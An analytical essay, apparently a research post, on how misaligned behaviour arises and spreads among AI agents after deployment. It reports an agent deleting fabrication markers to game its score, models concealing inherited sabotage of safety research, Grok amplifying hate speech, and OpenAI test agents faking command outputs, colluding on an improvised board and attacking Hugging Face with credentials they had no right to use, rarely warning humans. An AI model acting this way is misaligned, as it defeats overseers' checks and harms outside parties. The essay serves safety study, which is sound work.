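Collusion may spread more easily in this game than it would in practice, because the payoffs openly reward it and every agent sees the results. The agents were choosing whether to share information or keep it, and neither choice is especially harmful. They may have been working out which choice had the higher payoff, without giving up any value they held.

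In a third, more encouraging experiment, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some instructed to push it up and the rest to push it down. GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen3-4B increasingly made offers that went against their instructions. The DPO-trained agents rarely did so in any round, so training can survive some kinds of social pressure.

### The agent that removed the markers

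A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a practical version that tests changes instead of proving they are improvements. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. Some of the new agents join the archive and can become parents themselves.

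Lo and Zhao recount that an agent in this system removed the markers used to detect fabricated tool use, such as reporting the result of a program it never ran. The agent's perfect score was therefore not evidence that the fabrication had stopped.

Zhang, Clune and colleagues had fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so the agents could not alter them. This agent got its score by changing the evidence that the rules relied on. A developer who lets agents edit their own code therefore has to protect the logs and markers as well as the scoring program. A single incident doesn't show how often agents do this, but a system that favours high scores would tend to copy such an agent.

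*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes each agent's whole line of descendants into account when choosing which agents to develop further. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so it is an inner loop in the full sense.

### Whether selection is the cause

Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other. In one version, the model writes three answers to a question and then trains on the one it is most confident in. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), by two researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that selection among a model's outputs usually mattered less than the change in its training data.

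Researchers trained 108 models to misbehave in a known way, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, decreased in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, decreased in 72%. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% and usually got worse.

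To find out whether selection was responsible, Africa and Mani looked at the chance η(s) that an answer with score s is misaligned. Picking the best of several answers makes misalignment more common if η(s) rises with the score, makes it less common if η(s) falls, and has no effect if η(s) is flat. In most cases η(s) was nearly flat, and in one typical case it stayed between 47% and 56% across the whole range of scores. Training on a single answer, with no selection, often reduced reward hacking as much as picking from 16.

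They conclude that the main cause was probably the training text itself. When a model trains on its own answers to new questions, the subjects and style differ from those of the text that trained it to misbehave, and this difference alone can change its behaviour.

Sycophancy was an exception. Training on unselected answers lowered it by 0.7 percentage points, but training on the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8. Sycophantic answers tend to follow one template of agreement and praise, whereas models hack rewards in many ways, so a method that favours consistency also favours sycophancy. Ordinary post-training protected strongly against this increase. In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in the versions trained to follow instructions.

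This is evidence against one explanation of drift, but it doesn't suggest that learning during use is safe. Average scores for complying with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. That fits Shao and colleagues' finding that self-training weakens refusals even when the data look harmless. In AFlow's picking step, selecting among outputs also did seem to make an agent more harmful.

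Africa and Mani also applied each method only once. If selection gave a behaviour a 5% advantage, the effect would be hard to see in one round. But under the growth rule, the behaviour would rise from half of all outputs to 92% in 50 rounds. An inner loop running one round an hour could complete 50 rounds in just over two days.

People who oversee a learning system therefore need to watch both the data it learns from and the rule that selects that data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log of updates may not show drift if the rule for choosing the updates has also changed.

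### Three ways values could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sets out three ways in which a system's goals or values could change after release.

When a system keeps learning after release, developers lose control over how it generalises. They can remove examples that teach bad behaviour from its earlier training, but not from the work it then learns from. A person who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and an agent with similar incentives might change similarly.

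The second is reflection. An agent might notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, decide which matters more and record its decision for use in later sessions. Or it might replace many separate values with one simple principle, as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. Whether agents will do this is disputed, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. But according to the post, planning already involves questioning smaller goals, and the habit could extend to larger ones.

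The third is spread between instances, through shared memory or shared weight updates. Goals that include influencing other instances may have an advantage here.

The experiments give the most support to the first route. Refusals weakened after harmless coding practice, and a habit learned on easy maths problems carried over to hard ones. None of the experiments tests the second route. The agents in Han and colleagues' game reconsidered whether collusion would benefit them, but not their goals.

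These experiments partly support the third route. In the game, agents responded to each other's success, and the memory experiments show that stored text can change what an agent does. But none of the experiments tracked a new goal as it passed between instances over a long period.

### Bounded and readable updates

According to the LessWrong post, all these risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are unbounded if they can take the agent far from the version the developer tested, and opaque if people can't inspect what the agent has learned. Repeated changes to all of a model's weights are usually both, while changes to a short text memory are usually neither.

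If no one can find a bad note in a readable memory, the operator can clear the whole memory and return to the tested agent. In the experiments with false histories, unsafe behaviour disappeared when the agents had no memory, whereas extra safety training restored only about three points of what Absolute Zero had lost when its weights changed. A developer can also restore old weights, but this discards later improvements.

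Readable updates can still do a lot of damage. Text in an agent's memory caused the largest fall in refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiments, and the customer-service agent changed abruptly. People can read a note and miss the danger, especially if it looks like ordinary advice on repairing software. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent that stores all its learning in files could pass it to new instances without anyone moving its weights.

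Limiting how many weights can change is not a reliable safeguard either. In November 2026, MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The gain was unusually easy to get because, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes, Astra was fixing a known bug in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. But a small edit in the wrong place could presumably do comparable harm. A limit on behaviour, such as a minimum refusal rate after every update, would address the risk more directly, though it would catch only changes that somebody had thought to test for.

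The LessWrong post suggests not updating the agent on any output that a monitor rejects. The agent must not learn from the monitor's verdicts, because it would then learn to get past the monitor. Developers could also add a little training in good character each day, to counteract what the agent learns while working.

According to the post, companies will probably keep agents with unbounded, opaque updates mostly for internal use and offer the public tested snapshots. Open-weight versions will probably also appear once continual learning is widespread. If those are much more capable than agents with readable memories, other companies will be under pressure to release their own. Byrnes doubts how much a model can learn from its context alone, which suggests there would be some gap in capability.

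## Grok in July 2025 and the spread of behaviour through shared text

Text can carry a behaviour between instances even if nobody has given them a shared memory. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. When a user tags its account, an instance reads the thread, may search X and the web, and posts a reply that other users and later instances can read. For part of a day in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI traced this to Grok's instructions and the posts it was reading, which would mean its weights had not changed.

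### Sixteen hours on X

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company added a line to the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

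A second change followed on the night of Monday 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code behind the public bot, at about 11 pm Pacific time, accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. On Tuesday Grok produced a stream of antisemitic posts. In one thread it mistook a troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname for a real person celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It named Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with such people.

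xAI noticed the posts that morning and began to investigate. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm on Tuesday. NPR saw the text replies stop that afternoon. For a while Grok answered only with images, and then it stopped doing that too.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines instructing Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI's text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to give more weight to matching earlier posts than to answering responsibly or refusing. xAI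 removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

This explanation doesn't cover one widely shared reply about "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood. Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* dates that reply to 5 July, two days before the old instructions came back, though the site's editors are still checking this encyclopedia entry.

Some observers also doubted that instructions alone could have caused Grok's behaviour. Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* (2025), thought that new training data had probably contributed, and repeated a suggestion that xAI was already running its next model, Grok 4, on X. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No* (2025), was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but he wrote before xAI had disclosed the other three lines. An expert quoted by PBS, however, said that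 a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

Mowshowitz also passed on reports that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, behaved normally. This fits xAI's account that the faulty update affected only the public bot, although the two versions could have been running different weights. The quick repair also fits xAI's account. Grok's behaviour therefore probably changed this much while its weights were frozen, but nobody outside xAI has confirmed this.

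### One bad instruction or many copies

A bad instruction that reaches every instance at once can change how they all behave, even if no instance copies another. In May 2025, for example, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The July episode was partly the same kind of event, because all public instances received the old instructions at once.

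But Grok also copied the tone of the threads it was reading, and its replies then became part of those threads. Mowshowitz suggested that a model that sees it has written such replies goes on to predict what someone who writes that way would write next. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted it had misidentified the woman in the flood thread, then returned to the same story, sometimes in the same conversation.

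The name MechaHitler seems to have come from people. According to Know Your Meme, most of the replies in which Grok called itself MechaHitler appeared under one user's post, which already contained the word. Each instance could have taken the name from that post without reading other instances' replies. People then shared the most shocking replies and tried to provoke more, so users did much of the selecting. Screenshots are poor evidence of what Grok was responding to because, as Mowshowitz warned, a message to it can contain instructions that readers can't see.

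A simple model shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that in each round of posting, the instructions alone lead Grok to write *a* offensive replies. Suppose also that each offensive reply leads on average to R more in the next round, because Grok reads it or because people react to it. If R is below 1, the number of offensive replies per round settles at

a / (1−R),

and copying accounts for a share R of them. If R is 0.2, for example, a fifth of the offensive replies come from copying and the rest from the instructions. If R is above 1, the number grows every round, and repairing the instructions will not end it.

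When Grok came back after the repair, the site was full of posts about MechaHitler. Some users asked for the character to return, and Engadget quotes Grok telling them that the character had been a bug, so R was probably well below 1 by then. R may have been higher on 8 July, because Grok was still under instructions to match the tone of what it read, which would have raised R as well as *a*. One could estimate R for that day by comparing Grok's replies in threads with and without earlier hate speech, but xAI's explanation includes no such figures, and many of the posts are gone.

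The clearest case of copying came after xAI removed the old instructions. The company released Grok 4 later that week. By 13 July users were reporting that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler", according to TechIssuesToday (2025). xAI said on 15 July that Grok 4 has no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler joke.

In this case, a name that one system had used in public reached a newer model through text on the web. Replacing the model didn't help because the text was still there. Willison recorded xAI's fix, an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching for them. The company later added the words "even when asked". The example is small, since a name is much less than a goal, but it shows that text can carry something from one model version to another.

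### Mallen's argument

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, is concerned that misaligned values could spread between AI systems, which would be more serious than the spread of a name. He made the argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* in 2025 and developed it in a second post in 2026. "Memetic" spread means that ideas pass from one mind to another by copying, as jokes and customs do.

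1. An AI system with mostly good aims occasionally adopts a bad one, for example when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task in the real world.
2. This happens too rarely, or in circumstances too unlike a test, for the release check to reveal it.
3. An instance with a goal about the long-term future has a reason to influence other instances, because the goal is more likely to succeed if more of them work towards it.
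4. Instances can influence one another through shared files, the internet and memory stores.
5. A goal of this kind can therefore become common during use, even though it was rare or absent when the developer trained and tested the model.

If a bad goal appeared in one of every million sessions, a developer who ran 10,000 test sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with ten million sessions a day would produce ten cases a day on average. Running more test sessions may not help, because an instance may not consider an ambitious plan until it has real resources to carry it out.

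Memory makes testing harder still. Testers can fill a memory store with invented notes before release, but they can't easily reproduce months of use in which some notes survive, others disappear, and instances write new ones in response to what they have read.

Mallen (2025) gives the example of an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in a minor way, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory store that people can't read, which makes later instances care more about the issue. After many such notes, instances care enough to secretly tamper with the training data of future models. Mallen remarks that the motive might even be justifiable, but the developer would still have lost control.

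Mallen contrasts this route with deceptive alignment, in which a model already has a misaligned goal during training and behaves well to avoid correction. Such a model has to go undetected through nearly all of its training and testing, which a goal that first appears during use doesn't have to do. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, he therefore argues that spread during use could become dangerous at a lower level of capability, and he complains that most companies' risk reports ignore it.

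The third step shows why an instance would try to spread its goal, but not that it would succeed. Another instance might ignore a suspicious note or report it to a person, and current models are still poor at avoiding detection.

In 2025 Mallen said he knew of no clear example of a character trait spreading during use. A year later he cited Grok as one. The Grok case supports his fourth step, because text on the internet affected later replies. It doesn't support the third, because there is no sign that any instance was trying to recruit others, and people did most of the spreading.

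### Would selection in use favour such goals?

A commenter under the 2025 post argued that a model which finishes training without long-term misaligned goals is unlikely to acquire them later. Reinforcement learning selects strongly for whatever earns a high reward, while selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign. The two processes differ, but the same facts about a model affect both, so if harmful long-term goals were an easy way to do well, training would probably have produced them already.

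Selection also works more slowly on notes whose benefits take longer to appear. If a note survives because it helps six months later, selection can complete only two rounds a year, whereas a note that helps with a one-hour task can go through thousands. The commenter therefore expected short-term habits to crowd out long-term schemes.

The commenter also doubted that anyone could find a text that would turn a current model with fixed weights into a schemer, even by searching deliberately. On this view, the behaviours most likely to spread are ones that developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and reward hacking. The commenter conceded that the argument is weaker if a developer works hard against scheming during training but does nothing about it afterwards. In that case, the model might show no scheming at the end of training only because the developer had suppressed the underlying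 goal, and use could bring it back.

Mallen replied that he wasn't relying on selection to find these goals. He expects them to come from an ambitious task, reflection or an ideology. They would then persist because the instance acts to preserve them.

He also thinks that long-term goals arise more naturally in use than in training. What a model does in a training exercise has almost no effect after the exercise ends, except through the change to its weights. In use, its work lasts, and later instances can continue or undo it. Suppose an instance working on a long project notices that it could easily cheat to get a better score. If it does the work honestly, the next update may favour versions that cheat. An instance that cares about the project then has a reason to protect its present aims from the update, perhaps by only pretending to go along with it. Mallen expects continual learning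 to make this more common.

He agreed that good results from training lower the risk, but thought it was still at least as large as the risk of scheming that begins in training. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking is more natural during deployment, but still expected written memories to be fairly harmless.

The objection is strongest for current commercial systems, which have fixed weights and readable memories and mostly do short tasks. The evidence so far also fits the commenter's forecast. Stored coding strategies made SE-Agent refuse fewer harmful requests, and the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 shared exploits while trying to do well on a test. Neither case required a goal about the distant future.

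Mallen's argument is stronger for a system that works on one project for months and learns through its weights or through memories that people can't read. The objection also applies mainly to gradual selection, so it may not cover an instance that spreads its goal on purpose, which may not need many rounds. One change to Grok's instructions affected every public instance within hours, and an AI agent that could edit such instructions would be able to affect as many instances just as quickly.

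### Do models continue sabotage that they find in their context?

Both sides of this dispute make assumptions about what an instance does when it inherits bad behaviour from another. Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested part of this directly in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026). They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models the role of research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research and in whether it threatened the tested model's own future.

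In one version of the test, the agent received a task and worked on it alone, and none of the four models sabotaged the research. For the other version, the researchers used a separate model to write realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research, including its reasoning, and cut each record off partway through. The tested model received a record as its own history and had to carry on from there, either continuing the sabotage or pointing it out and correcting it.

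| Model | Continued the sabotage | Hid it when continuing | Readers needed for spread to keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to count | No number is enough |

The third column covers cases in which the inherited record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. It gives the share in which the model's reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. UK AISI doesn't know why this was so common in Mythos Preview. A person who read only the output would usually have missed the problem.

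The last column is a calculation that is not in the study. If m instances read each record and a fraction c of them continue the sabotage, one saboteur produces c × m more on average. This number is R from the Grok example, and sabotage keeps spreading only if R is above 1. At Mythos Preview's rate of 7%, sabotage soon dies out if each record passes to only one successor, since it has about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving two handovers. If 100 instances read the same record, about seven continue the sabotage, and each of them can affect 100 more.

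The calculation assumes that each instance that continues the sabotage leaves a record as persuasive as the one it read, and that nobody intervenes. It probably overstates how dangerous an ordinary shared file is, because a model may be influenced more by what looks like its own history than by a note from elsewhere. But it shows that sabotage can spread when many instances read the same text, even if only a small fraction of them continue it.

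A developer can reduce the spread of behaviour by limiting how many instances share a memory. Redwood Research suggests keeping several independent memory stores and deleting their contents from time to time. It also suggests monitoring the instances with a copy of the model that has no access to the memory, since a bad note can't influence an instance that never reads it. But this monitor may lack the information it needs to recognise a bad action. Developers could also count how often instances refer to each item in memory, which might reveal a note that is spreading unusually fast.

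The result for Opus 4.7 is encouraging because it suggests that a developer can make a capable model resistant to this kind of influence, though the study doesn't show whether the resistance would extend to other kinds of misbehaviour. A model that continues the sabotage also doesn't necessarily have the saboteur's goal. It may be continuing the pattern in the text, as a language model given half a story tends to finish it in the same style. The damage in that task would be the same, but the behaviour would be less likely to carry over to unrelated tasks.

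All four models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. A model may also notice that someone else wrote part of its conversation history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, warn that this could undermine many safety studies, because researchers often insert text into a model's side of a conversation. A model might refuse to continue a history it recognises as planted, yet go along with the same behaviour in a history it takes to be real.

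### Personas that users copied from chat to chat

The AISI test covers one step of spread under controlled conditions. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes what may be many steps in ordinary use, but its evidence is much weaker. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The personalities had similar interests, including consciousness, recursion and above all spirals, so she calls them "Spiral Personas".

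She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the next three months and a sudden increase at the start of April. She thinks OpenAI's update of 27 March was the main cause, rather than the more notorious one a month later. Some users attributed the increase to ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, but OpenAI announced that feature on 10 April, after the increase had begun.

Many of these users later published text for other people to paste into their own chatbots. Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona, and "spore" for a longer store of information about one particular persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new chat or in another company's model. Users posted seeds and spores on Reddit, on Discord servers and on their own websites. They also passed messages between chatbots. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a comment in which one user joked that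 "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

These steps form a complete inner loop with frozen weights. A chatbot writes a seed, a user posts it, another user pastes it into a new chat, and the resulting persona may write another seed. The texts vary, and people select among them by choosing which ones to share. A person has to do the copying, so a cycle probably takes hours or days. Agents that read and write shared files could complete the same cycle without waiting for a person.

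Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them produced a persona of the right kind. This is some evidence that the text can work on a model other than the one that wrote it, but the test was very small and had no comparison group, and she judged the results by her own impression. Most seeds, as she says, are little more than instructions to take on a certain character, which chatbots are good at following.

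The bigger difficulty, which also arises with Grok, is that an update could have made GPT-4o prone to this character. Thousands of instances could then have produced it independently, and users with similar interests would have found one another afterwards. Lopez's account partly supports this, since she believes GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce these personas without prompting. She is also unsure whether the personas share an ideology or merely drift towards the same themes.

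The cases in other companies' models are better evidence of copying. Lopez found no direct report of such an awakening in another model from anyone who had not used ChatGPT first, which suggests that users brought the persona with them. But her search covered mainly people who post on Reddit, so it can't show how common these personas were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, or how many seeds had no effect.

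Her comparison with parasites is also open to dispute. A biological parasite need not intend anything, and she uses the word for personas that depend on their users and harm them, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks most of the personas fit this description, though some seem harmless or even helpful. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users may simply believe they are helping conscious beings in trouble. Such misguided altruism would explain the copying without giving the persona any aim of its own. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the comparison should be judged by what it predicts.

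Whether the copying comes from the persona's goals or the user's makes little difference to the spread of a behaviour, but more to what would stop it. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly removed the posts, so users set up their own forums. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o, but it couldn't recall text that people had saved elsewhere. Some users published long manifestos, hoping AI companies would train future models on them. If that happened, text from the inner loop would enter the outer loop, and the developer would have to find it in the training data before it affected a new version's weights.

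## OpenAI's test agents in July 2026: how a course of action spread

The personas that Lopez describes needed people to carry their text from chat to chat. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents passed text to one another directly. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and during the tests some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

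OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

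Nobody could read that much in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, so the counts are approximate, and they warn that it may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

### How agents reached the board

The ExploitGym test gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks the agent to use the flaw to retrieve hidden text. Some of the tasks are impossible. All the agents could install software from the same internal store. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder in the store and used the folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted messages there, and after six hours 76 had. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of those found the messages too.

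Agents could read invitations on the board only after finding it, so nearly all of the 1,200 must have got there by exploring the software store. This suggests a shared habit more than copying. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part. But the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

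Agents in training runs had already begun leaving notes for one another in the same store in May. After heavy use by agents made the store fail, OpenAI replaced it with an empty one on 6 July, which deleted the notes. It restarted the tests the next day. By 17:00 on 8 July some agents had set up a new board. The agent that started the main board about five hours later didn't know about the earlier one.

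OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that they generalised this to improvised channels when the tool was missing. Training then sometimes rewarded the use of these channels. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, notes passed between running instances helped shape the weights of a model it later tested, and deleting the notes could not undo that.

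### From a fifth of the board to nearly all of it

On 10 July, an agent posted a way to access Hugging Face. At about 04:40 the next morning, the same agent found a better one, which another agent reproduced and shared.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Participation in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent finds the better method | About 20% of agents on the board |
| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | Busiest hour for joining | About 100 agents join |
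| 11 July, 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack | Over 90% |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once | Falls steeply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest | Ends |

Participation therefore grew within a single day and was already falling on 12 July. Its growth rate can only be estimated roughly, because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the times and don't give an exact time at which participation passed 90%. A rise from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds of taking part by 36, from 0.25 to 9. If that took until 16:00, the odds doubled about every 2.2 hours, or about every 1.4 hours if it was complete by noon. Growth was uneven, since many agents joined soon after the method appeared on the board and hundreds more switched to the attack around noon.

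Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Roughly 200 of the 700 agents that joined had come to the board later, and those that arrived during the attack joined very quickly.

OpenAI didn't stop the growth, and nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning.

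On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence connecting its agents to the attack. That was about nine days after the rush began, roughly 19 times as long as the attack took to take over the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main points that OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

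OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the board's importance in early July. Faster detection alone might not have helped, because some people had seen the board without recognising the danger.

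### What the agents took from one another

Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a way to work out the hidden text for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they didn't because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. Much of the work on the board over the next few days, including the attack, followed from the agents' mistaken expectation.

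It is hard to tell how the mistake spread. The board's founder sent a file of notes to a second agent that arrived with the same task, and told it that the scorer was strict. The second agent later organised the work of hundreds of others. Agents could also have got the idea from the published ExploitGym paper, which many had read. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* says that the public version of the test does penalise answers obtained in the wrong way, so many agents may have made the same reasonable guess separately.

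In other cases the transcripts show both independent invention and copying. On 9 July an agent created a folder as a personal inbox, but no agent used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created its own inbox because the main list had become too long. A third inbox appeared later that day, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and decided to adopt the convention. That agent's inbox eventually held 124 entries.

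A technique for faking the recorded output of a command spread further. At least three agents seem to have found one independently, but other agents didn't adopt it. On the afternoon of 9 July, a fourth agent published a version with ready-to-use code. At least 30 agents had faked an output by the end of the day, and the total eventually reached 96. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. If only the first four agents would have faked an output without the shared code, copying accounts for about 87% of the first 30. The version that spread was the one with ready-to-use code, so there was selection as well as copying.

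Agents also took orders, and in a random sample of 30, nine had received work that traced back to one organiser. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the reluctant agent's own chances were already gone and that the result would "save hundreds". But the recruiters were seeking help with a test that would soon be over, which is very different from the lasting goals that worry Mallen.

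### Why they joined, and how few refused

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main reason per agent, it put about 60% under the scorer and 30% under solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

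OpenAI's report emphasizes stealing answers more than the other account does. The two are closer than they seem, because a record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, and neither finds that they were trying to harm Hugging Face.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and did not take part. Another chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

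Objections did sometimes work. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. The second agent's own discoveries had made the attack possible. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

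No agent tried to warn a person, and only three to six across all the transcripts considered it. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Others reported the problem to the message board instead.

A participation rate above 90% is much higher than the rate in UK AISI's test, in which Claude models continued another agent's sabotage at most 7% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models came from different companies and the sabotage would not have helped the Claude models with their task, whereas OpenAI's agents with impossible tasks could use what the attack might reveal.

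### Copying or a common disposition

The board worked as a shared memory, and the technique for faking outputs went through a complete inner loop there, in which several versions appeared, agents preferred the usable ones, and later agents built on them. The agents' weights were fixed during the tests, so they did not learn by updating their weights, as SEAL does.

Joining the attack is harder to classify, because the agents may have acted alike without imitating each other. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and the same false idea of the scorer. The post of 11 July may only have alerted hundreds of agents to an opportunity that each would have taken even if no other agent had. One agent's reasoning contains both explanations: "However task impossible,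 peers doing it. We should continue."

The evidence suggests that the agents copied the method but were mostly already willing to use it. In May, agents in two training runs had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has found no link between the later of these episodes and the July attack. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. These low counts are weak evidence against imitation, since an agent can imitate others without writing that it is doing so.

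An experiment could separate the two explanations. OpenAI would run the same model on the same impossible tasks, giving some agents no board, some a board that describes the method, and some a board that also shows many other agents using it. If agents without a board attacked as often as the rest, a common disposition would be enough to explain the attack. If the description raised the rate of attacks, that would mean agents were copying the method. If seeing others take part raised the rate further, that would mean they were also copying the decision to join.

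OpenAI could answer part of this question from existing records. It ran tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, and it could count how many of those with impossible tasks tried to attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from agents connected with the board or the attack, so they had no comparison group. They also couldn't run the experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and says its own researchers can't use it. Commenters on LessWrong criticised this, along with the narrow questions OpenAI had set and its right to remove non-public information from the published report.

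The answer affects how to prevent a repeat. Closing the board would stop agents from sharing methods there, but each agent with an impossible task would still look for a way to cheat. Making agents less inclined to cheat could help even where they can still share methods. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate.

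### What remained when the agents stopped

The messages and files outlasted the agents that wrote them. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted a convention for signing messages that the earlier group had invented. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, with different weights, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access to it. They needed no contact with the earlier agents to do this.

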